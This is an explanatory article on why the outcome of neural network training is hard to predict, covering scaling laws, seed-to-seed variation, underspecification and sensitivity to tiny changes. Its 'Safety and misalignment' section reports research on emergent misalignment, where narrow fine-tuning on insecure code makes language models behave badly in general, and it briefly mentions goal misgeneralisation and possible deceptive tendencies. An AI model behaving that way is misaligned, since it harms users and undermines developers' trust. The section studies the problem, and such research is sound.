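# Predicting the outcome of neural network training, and designing optimisers that converge on known distributions

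## What would it mean to predict where training ends?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Some are weights, which multiply the signals in the network, and others are biases, which shift those signals up or down. A toy network may have a dozen parameters, while a large language model has billions. Each complete setting of the parameters is a point in parameter space, and training is a search through that space. It starts at a random point and takes many small steps toward points where the network makes smaller errors on a set of examples. Training usually finds a setting that works well, but a large network has an enormous number of such settings. They are not all alike, and nobody can predict which one a run will reach.

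The UK government's AI Security Institute funds research on this problem in the hope that people who can predict the outcome of training can also steer it toward safer models. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on an optimiser built to follow a known probability distribution.

### A single training run

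*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a training run. The architecture is the formula $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The dataset pairs inputs with desired outputs. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is usually the average over a body of text of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The optimiser is the rule that changes the parameters.

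Nearly every optimiser for neural networks uses the gradient, written $\nabla L(\theta)$. This is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little while the others stayed put. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of each step.

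Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through the whole dataset, which takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch, at each step. This estimate is right on average, but each one has a random error, so the path jitters. Momentum and Adam are two common refinements. With momentum, the optimiser steps along a decaying sum of past gradients, so that movement in a steady direction builds up and zigzags partly cancel. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter with small but steady gradients then moves about as far per step as one with large gradients. These rules follow different paths over the same loss, and they may stop at different points when many are equally low.

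Training starts from random parameters, usually drawn from a bell curve, and goes through the data in a random order. A single number, the seed, fixes the computer's random choices. Some researchers use separate seeds for separate choices. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses one seed to set the initial parameters and another to shuffle the data, and its training runs have no other source of randomness.

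Anyone running this procedure can record every weight and every gradient, and Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. With the seed fixed, the run itself is a perfect predictor of the outcome, at least in principle. A useful prediction must therefore take less computation than the run it concerns, or cover many runs at once.

### Loss, function and behaviour

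The final loss is the easiest thing to forecast. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of such a scaling law:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-b}$$

$C$ may stand for model size, amount of data or compute. $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss stays above however large $C$ becomes, and $A$ and $b$ are fitted positive constants. The exponent $b$ tends to be small in language models. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains the three terms of the widely used Chinchilla law. The first is a floor that represents the inherent unpredictability of text, the second shrinks as the number of parameters grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training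 tokens grows.

Forecasts of this kind can be very accurate. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the developers' own description of one model in the open Delphi suite, reports that they registered a forecast for their largest run in advance and came within 0.2 per cent of its final loss. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model with 300 times the compute used for the forecast. Forecasting is easier because chance changes the final loss so little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model.

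Still, a scaling law is a fitted curve, and nobody can reliably derive its exponent from the data and the architecture, as Simon and colleagues concede. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that different regimes have different slopes. Researchers also disagree about how small the models used to fit the law can be. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found laws built from small models unreliable, but argues that they hold even at a few million parameters with rigorous tuning and careful extrapolation.

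Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Marin does forecast some test scores, but indirectly. Small models score near chance on these tests even while the probability they give to the right answer is slowly rising, so the team extrapolates that probability and then converts it into a score.

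Even a perfect prediction of the loss would not tell us which function the network computes, because a loss is an average and very different functions can have the same loss. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two weights, and its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If the training data consist of the input (1, 1) with the desired output 2, the squared-error loss is $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, which is zero for every pair of weights that add up to 2.

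If gradient descent starts at the weights (0.5, −0.5), the loss is 4 and the gradient is (−4, −4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.9, −0.1) and the loss drops to 1.44. The two entries of the gradient are always equal here, so every step adds the same amount to both weights, and the run converges to (1.5, 0.5). A second run that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) converges to (0.5, 1.5). Both networks end with zero loss, but for the input (1, 0) the first outputs 1.5 and the second outputs 0.5. More training examples of the same sort, such as (3, 3) with the answer 6, would not change this, and both networks would pass a test on new examples with equal inputs.

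D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data (data from the same source that the developers kept out of training). They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The two-weight network is such a system. They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which a bad shortcut lowers the loss. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Two identically trained networks should share a defect of this kind, which would make it easy to foresee. A defect caused by underspecification is harder to foresee because it can appear with one seed and not with another.

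Models trained with different random seeds can have equal scores but make very different predictions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two seeds that both reach 60 per cent accuracy while only 20 per cent of their predictions overlap. This is the smallest possible overlap, since two models that are each right on 60 per cent of the questions must both be right on at least 20 per cent of them.

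One could also try to predict the network's internal structure and its behaviour in situations that training never covered. Strictly speaking, that behaviour is part of the function, since a function fixes the output for every input, but there is a practical reason to treat it separately. Developers can test a network on inputs that resemble the training data, but they cannot list every unfamiliar situation, so they would like to know how the network arrives at its answers. The AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, notes that training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different networks: some memorise while others generalise, and some develop separable internal parts while others stay entangled. It adds that some may develop deceptive tendencies, though this is more a concern about what could happen than an observed result.

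Some evidence suggests that the optimiser matters at this level. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a language model behave badly in general. Jason, who worked with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, reports in a 2026 LessWrong post that the choice of optimiser strongly influences the effect, while model size and family barely seem to. Optimisers that concentrated the weight changes into fewer directions caused more misalignment. These comparisons were made after training and are far from a forecast, but they suggest that the effect could be predicted.

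### Distributions over trained networks

If we can't predict the exact network a run will produce, we can instead try to predict the probability of each possible outcome. If we repeat a run many times and change only the seed, the trained networks, or solutions, end at different points in parameter space. The distribution over solutions is the pattern these points would form after infinitely many repetitions. We can easily derive it in the two-weight example because gradient descent never changes the difference between the weights. If both weights start as independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the solutions form a bell curve along the line $w_1+w_2=2$, centred on (1, 1).

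The distribution over trained models is different from the distribution over a single model's outputs, though people often confuse them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question in different ways without any change to its parameters. Suppose that developers train ten models that, taken together, refuse a dangerous request 70 per cent of the time. Each model might refuse seven times in ten, or seven models might always refuse and three never. Questioning one model repeatedly would expose the problem in the first case, but could miss it in the second if that model was one of the seven that always refuse. Predicting the outcome of training involves uncertainty about which model will come out. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models* (2025)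 involves both kinds of uncertainty, since it measures how much the output distributions of models differ when their seeds differ.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, write the two distributions side by side. With $w$ for the parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the data,

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\; p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

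The factor $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the output distribution of one network. The factor $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the posterior, a distribution over networks. It is formed by taking a prior, which is a distribution over parameters chosen before seeing any data, and weighting each parameter setting by how well it explains the data. The integral averages the outputs of all networks, weighted by the posterior. Ordinary training uses a single parameter setting instead of this average.

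A posterior expresses what a reasoner should believe about the parameters. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) describes it as uncertainty over which setting is correct given limited data. The distribution over solutions instead describes where an optimiser actually ends up. The two distributions are the same in the two-weight example if the prior is the bell curve from which the starting weights were drawn and the data contain no noise. We can't assume they match for large networks.

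To describe where optimisers that keep moving at random end up, we need two more ideas, the stationary distribution and the mixing time. Suppose a process hops between two basins, each a connected region of low loss around a minimum. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of leaving basin A for B and a 30 per cent chance of leaving B for A. In the long run it spends three quarters of its time in A, wherever it starts. This 75–25 split is its stationary distribution, the one the process settles into and then keeps. The mixing time is how long the process must run before its distribution is nearly independent of the starting point. It is short here, since a process that starts in B has a 74.5 per cent chance of being in A after ten steps. If both hops were a thousand times rarer, the stationary distribution would be the same, but the chance of being in A after ten steps would be only 0.3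 per cent. A stationary distribution therefore describes the end of a training run only if the run outlasts the mixing time.

A known distribution is a probability density over parameters that we can write down before training, up to a constant factor. The posterior is one example. It is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which measures how well the parameters fit the data. We can compute this product, $q(\theta)$, for any parameters $\theta$ without first finding a good network. The posterior density is $q(\theta)/Z$, where $Z$ is the integral of $q$ over all of parameter space. With billions of parameters, no computer can calculate $Z$ directly.

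To compare two solutions one does not need it, because $Z$ cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)} = \frac{q(\theta_1)}{q(\theta_2)}$$

In the small example, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit the data perfectly, so only the prior distinguishes them. With a standard bell curve as the prior for each weight, the density at (1, 1) is about 2.7 times the density at (2, 0).

A ratio of densities compares two points, however, not the regions where training ends. The probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density, and in many dimensions a difference in volume can easily outweigh a difference in density. A basin with ten times the density of its neighbour, but half the width in each of ten directions, holds only about a hundredth as much probability. Wilson and Izmailov make the same distinction when they write that solutions of high posterior density may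 generalise poorly while most of the posterior mass lies with solutions that generalise well. Comparing densities at points is even less adequate for predicting a kind of behaviour. To find the probability that training yields a network that has merely memorised its data, one would have to total the density over every parameter setting that counts as memorising, or draw many networks from the distribution and test them.

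## How much do runs differ when only chance differs?

The most direct way to study the distribution over solutions is to repeat the same training with different seeds. Some researchers have done this three times and others tens of thousands of times. The resulting networks look almost identical on some measures and very different on others.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In 2018 Noah Weber and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network on an artificial task, replacing symbols in a sequence. The copies scored above 99 per cent on the standard test, but their scores on one test of generalisation ranged from nearly zero to over 90 per cent. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen asked whether the same thing happens with natural language.

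"BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" fine-tuned (trained further) 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, each with a small classifier on top. The training data was MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples.

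On new pairs from the same collection, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two copies agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, which detects networks that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. That shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, where random guessing would score 50 per cent, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19 per cent and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

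Scores on some other parts of HANS did not vary this much between copies. When the first sentence was in the passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor") and the second swapped the roles, no copy scored above 4 per cent, so a developer could find this shared defect by testing a single copy.

The copies also seem to fall into groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that the copies that did well on this kind of word overlap lie in a different low-loss basin from those that failed.

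### Underspecification in working systems

All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues did repeat it, pretraining a larger version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuning each result 20 times. The 100 networks again stayed within about one percentage point of each other on MNLI and varied far more on HANS. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07, so picking the network with the best MNLI score would hardly help in getting a good HANS score.

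The researchers found a similar pattern in the use of stereotypes. On one task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, the networks all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. But the correlation between each network's choices and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A network could do either task well without relying heavily on the stereotype, and the seed influenced how much it relied on it.

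D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on far more images. The BiT runs differed in their seeds and in the type of distribution used to initialise the last layer's weights. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, followed by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

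| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

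Pixelation increased the spread between the ResNet-50 copies about twentyfold, while a change in brightness had little effect. The larger model was much more accurate on every test, but on images with altered contrast its copies differed from each other more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

Accuracy can also vary widely between runs because the test set is small. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions and found that accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than on the whole test set. To check whether this was noise, they shuffled the skin-type labels and measured how much accuracy varied within the random groups. Compared with these groups, the variation was ordinary for one skin type (p = 0.29) and unusually large for another (p = 0.03), though they treat the second result as exploratory.

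### When the variation is mostly noise

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) argues that much of the variation on standard tests is noise of this kind. Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. The longest runs went through the data 64 times and averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The best and worst of these runs differed by 1.4 points, which could be mistaken for a real difference in quality.

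Jordan tested this by splitting the 10,000 test images into halves. If some seeds produced better networks, the networks that did well on one half should also do well on the other. The quarter of networks that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage on the first half was luck specific to those images.

His explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2 per cent of the runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 22.0 per cent of runs should get both right, and 21.8 per cent did. Each network's score then behaves like the average of many separate coin flips, one per image, each with its own bias. With $\varepsilon_i$ for the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong and $n$ for the number of images, the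 variance of the test error between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Jordan proves that the measured variance minus the predicted variance, slightly rescaled, estimates how much the networks' accuracy varies on the whole population of similar images. The estimated standard deviation is only 0.033 points.

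For tasks with two classes, he also shows how to predict the noise without thousands of runs. Repeated runs are roughly calibrated as a group: among images that 30 per cent of networks call a cat, about 30 per cent really are cats. Now take a group of images for which a share $q$ of networks choose the first class. A share $q$ of these images belong to that class, and a network gets each one wrong with probability $1-q$. The rest belong to the second class, and a network gets each one wrong with probability $q$. The average error is therefore $2q(1-q)$. The variance of the error on a single image is $q(1-q)$, exactly half as much. If errors on different images are independent, it follows that

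$$\text{variance of the test error} \approx \frac{\text{average error}}{2n}$$

With an average error of 5 per cent and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation would be about 0.16 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it fitted the measured spread with $R^2 = 0.996$. The formula predicts the spread between runs this well only because the differences between them mostly cancel out in the average.

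The argument does not cover unstable training or unfamiliar data. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation of underlying accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so a lucky seed really did produce a better network for the larger model. Across 1,000 training runs of an ImageNet classifier, the underlying standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan could not explain why the differences grow when the data change, but the result agrees with what McCoy and D'Amour found.

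Even for ordinary data, he shows only that the networks are equally accurate on average. Almost two thirds of his networks misclassified the first of the two images above. If that mistake were dangerous, it would matter a great deal which network a developer had.

Recent work on fine-tuning suggests that the noise can also be larger than people assume. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports repeated runs of LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The seed set the starting values of some of those matrices and the order of the data. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote, which reflects only the limited size of the test. In Jordan's experiment, the variation was 0.149 points, smaller than the usual error bar of about 0.23 points for his accuracy and test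 size.

### Language models pretrained from scratch

Repeating a language model's pretraining takes much more compute than repeating its fine-tuning. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest open collections of repeated pretraining runs. It has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and includes copies of each model saved throughout training. The seed set both the initial parameters and how the training text was shuffled and packed into batches.

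Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent between seeds in all but two of the fifty runs. Both exceptions were at the largest model size, and in both the loss spiked during training and accuracy fell. Answers to individual questions varied much more. By the end of training, agreement between models measured by Cohen's kappa was around 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If chance agreement were 25 per cent, this would mean that two models gave the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions.

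Scores for gender bias also varied a lot, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' actual biases vary less than the scores. This is a reason for some caution about the stereotype results above.

They also tried to recognise bad runs from statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance. The two failing runs began to look unusual long before their test scores dropped. A statistical model of these changes, fitted to runs of 31 million parameters or more, could account for over 90 per cent of the variation in final performance among the 410-million-parameter runs. But a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so this method would save little computation.

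### Abilities that appear with some seeds and not others

Averages can hide the fact that some networks have learned a skill while others have not. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such splits by training many more copies of each model than usual. In one experiment they trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model per size could easily see a sudden jump, because one model happened to fall in the weaker cluster and the next in the stronger one.

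They found the same split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models. To avoid full pretraining, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then retrained the model on mixtures of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 80 times for each mixture. When 10 per cent of the data were exam questions, some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent exam questions, or with a model three times as large, every copy learned the format.

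Pass-or-fail scoring can create two clusters out of a smooth range of ability, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the exam questions, which can change by any small amount. The two clusters remained. The training loss of 80 copies, however, formed a single smooth cluster, so the split can't be seen from that loss alone.

The researchers also trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which depends on the sentence's grammatical structure, and a cruder rule based on word order. With three layers, the models scored around 70 per cent on sentences where the rules give different answers, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 copies scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger models followed a rule more consistently,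 but which rule they followed still depended on chance. Using a larger model may therefore increase some differences between seeds.

For other abilities, the seed mainly affects when they appear. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten seeds at each of the same five sizes as PolyPythias. On a task that required a model to continue a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models succeeded, but at different points in training. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped, so if training had stopped earlier, some of the ten might have seemed unable to do the task. The tasks were simple, and the researchers say that more sophisticated abilities in larger models might behave differently.

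### Safety and misalignment

There is less evidence about the behaviours that matter most for safety. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three seeds to study human-like cognitive biases in language models, and explains that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated fine-tuning with different seeds and scored how harmful the models' answers were. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, could end up with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82. Some of this gap may come from the random choice of words in each answer, since the scores varied more when the researchers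 also allowed that randomness.

The results on emergent misalignment are more mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, using several seeds. Only two became misaligned consistently. The other ten may include both models that never became misaligned and models that did with some seeds, and the two groups would call for different precautions. Larger models were more susceptible, which conflicts with Jason's report that size barely matters.

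Differences in training data can also make these results hard to reproduce, even if the seed has no effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training could quickly reverse it, but most of this apparent recovery vanished once they controlled for response length.

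Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some signs that the outcome is predictable. They varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to look for other solutions, but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict detailed alignment scores from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. They didn't vary the seed, so this is only indirect evidence about chance.

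The question-forming models are a small analogue of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Both rules fitted the training examples and gave different results only on new kinds of sentence. Some networks learned the intended rule and others the wrong one, even though they were trained the same way. A grammatical rule is much simpler than a goal, so we cannot infer from this how often a large model would learn the wrong goal.

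### What is stable across seeds

Final loss, average accuracy on familiar data, and some of the information inside the network are usually stable across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic properties from their models' internal signals, and the classifiers worked about equally well for every seed. The main stages of training also came at similar times, with some variation at the largest model size.

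Answers to individual questions vary much more between runs. So do abilities that a model is only just large enough to learn, or has barely enough examples to learn. Behaviour on unfamiliar data also varies much more, and the experiments showing this fit the idea of underspecification.

Nobody knows how far these findings extend to the largest models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a suite of ten Llama models with 7 billion parameters each, trained from different seeds, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public. Even ten runs would be too few to rule out a rare outcome. If 5 per cent of seeds led to a dangerous behaviour, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten runs showed it. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once would require 59 runs.

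## Why can the end point not be calculated in advance?

Nobody can calculate the result of training a large network without doing the training, even though the update rule, the starting parameters and the order of the data can all be known in advance. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the data alone don't determine which one training reaches. Tiny changes early in training also lead to different networks, so a small error in a theory's early predictions can become a large one by the end. Finally, the equations that mathematicians know how to solve usually don't apply to steps as large as those used in training.

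### Many settings fit equally well

Take a network with one input $x$, one hidden neuron and two weights, $u$ and $v$, whose output is $uvx$. If the only training example pairs the input 1 with the desired output 1, we can write the loss as

$$L(u,v) = \tfrac12 (uv-1)^2$$

The loss is zero at (1, 1), at (2, 0.5), and everywhere else on the curve $uv = 1$. To find out where on this curve training ends, it is easiest to imagine that the steps are infinitely small. This idealisation is called gradient flow, and here it gives

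$$\frac{du}{dt} = -(uv-1)\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -(uv-1)\,u$$

If we multiply the first equation by $u$ and the second by $v$, their right-hand sides become identical. This means that $u^2$ and $v^2$ always change at the same rate, so $u^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value, $c$. The run must end where $uv=1$ and $u^2-v^2=c$, which gives

$$u^2 = \frac{c+\sqrt{c^2+4}}{2}$$

A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) has $c = 0$ and ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (2, 0) has $c = 4$ and ends near (2.06, 0.49). So we can calculate the end point for this network without training it.

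The constant comes from a symmetry. Doubling $u$ and halving $v$ does not change the output, so the loss is flat in that direction and the gradient has no component along it. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) prove in *Neural Mechanics* that, under gradient flow, a broad class of symmetries of the loss leads to conserved quantities, much as Noether's theorem links symmetries to conservation laws in physics.

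Standard networks have several such symmetries. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's output. Under gradient flow, the sum of the squares of the incoming weights and bias minus the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights therefore stays constant. Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's signals to a standard size, so the length of the neuron's weight vector does not affect the output, and gradient flow keeps that length constant. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) links a rotational symmetry in attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to each other, to further conserved quantities.

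The small example is solvable because the conserved quantity and the condition $uv=1$ give two equations for two unknowns. A large network has far too few conserved quantities to fix its end point. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) cites a proof by Marcotte and colleagues that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has only one independent conserved quantity per hidden neuron. With 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, such a network has 101,000 weights but only 1,000 conserved quantities.

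Real training also breaks the conservation laws, because its steps have a finite length. In the example, a little algebra shows that each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by

$$1-\alpha^2(uv-1)^2$$

If a run starts at (2, 0) with a learning rate of 0.01, the difference shrinks by only about a tenth of a per cent in total. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first two steps lead to (2, 1) and then (1.5, 0), and the run settles near (1.46, 0.68), far from the end point of gradient flow. Minibatch noise does not break the laws by itself, since every minibatch's gradient has the same symmetry, but it affects the drift once the steps are finite. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also breaks the laws.

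Kunin and colleagues derived corrected equations that allow for these effects and tested them on VGG-16, an image classifier with millions of parameters. The equations matched the measurements almost perfectly, and for one version of the network they covered 12,751 combinations of parameters. However, most of them can't be used to predict a run in advance, because they include the size of the gradients, added up over the whole run, which is known only when the run ends. The exceptions are the equations for certain sums of weights in the last layer, which shrink toward zero at a rate that depends only on the weight decay.

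Predicting a network's parameters can reveal nothing about its behaviour. Failing to predict them can also be harmless, as in the two-weight example, where every solution computes the same function, which returns its input. Larger networks, however, often end with different functions when the seed changes, and a change far smaller than a new seed can have the same effect.

### Small differences grow

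Even in the two-weight example, a small change in the starting point can greatly change the end point. Under gradient flow, a run that starts at (0.5, −0.49) ends near (1, 1), while one that starts at (0.49, −0.5) ends near (−1, −1). The weight with the larger square can never change sign, so the other weight has to end with the same sign to make the product 1.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the smallest change that would affect a real network. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-14, on CIFAR-10, then trained it again with everything identical except for one randomly chosen weight in the first layer. They changed it by a single bit, the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the accuracies of the two networks differed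 by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, one had reached 41 per cent and the other 31 per cent, though both finished at about 90 per cent.

They then repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a different weight each time, and compared the results with 100 runs in which every source of randomness varied. The table shows the percentage of the time that two runs gave different answers, for this and other networks. The ImageNet figures come from 20 runs instead of 100.

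| Network and data | All randomness varied | One bit changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| Small classifier, handwritten digits | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Changing one bit had about as much effect as changing everything, except on the easy task of recognising digits, so fixing the seed may not be enough to repeat a run. Summers and Dinneen found a similar spread when only the output of cuDNN varied. cuDNN is a library of low-level routines for graphics processors that by default gives very slightly different results each time. Switching off this variation slows the routines by about 15 per cent.

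A one-bit change did not alter any predictions in linear models, whose loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. The sensitivity appeared as soon as Summers and Dinneen added one hidden layer.

Repeating the run exactly still gives the end point, but this sensitivity rules out many approximate calculations. A formula that gets one weight wrong in the tenth decimal place after the first step introduces the same kind of error as the altered bit.

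The sensitivity fades as training goes on. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained each of several networks for a certain number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They measured the error of networks at points along the straight line between the two copies' final weights. If the error rose by less than two percentage points, they counted the copies as having reached the same region. When they copied the networks before any training, only the smallest network met this criterion. For the others, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing.

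Copies of every network passed the straight-line test if they shared the first part of their training. They needed to share 1.5 per cent of the run for VGG-16 and 3 per cent for ResNet-20, both on CIFAR-10. For two larger networks on ImageNet, they needed to share 16 per cent (Inception-v3) and 20 per cent (ResNet-50). Copies made later have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues also trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, and the results hardly changed. Earlier work found curved paths of low error between networks that fail the straight-line test, so "basin" in these experiments means something narrower than a connected region of low loss.

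In that design, the copies receive different noise for the rest of the run, so one cannot tell whether the noise pushes them apart or training itself amplifies a small gap. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated the two explanations by altering one copy once and then training both on the same data in the same order. Altering a single weight of a ResNet-20 at the start of training was enough to put the copies in different basins. The same alterations had much less effect when made just 0.5 per cent of the way through the run. After half the run, an alteration had to be about a tenth as large as the starting weights to make a difference.

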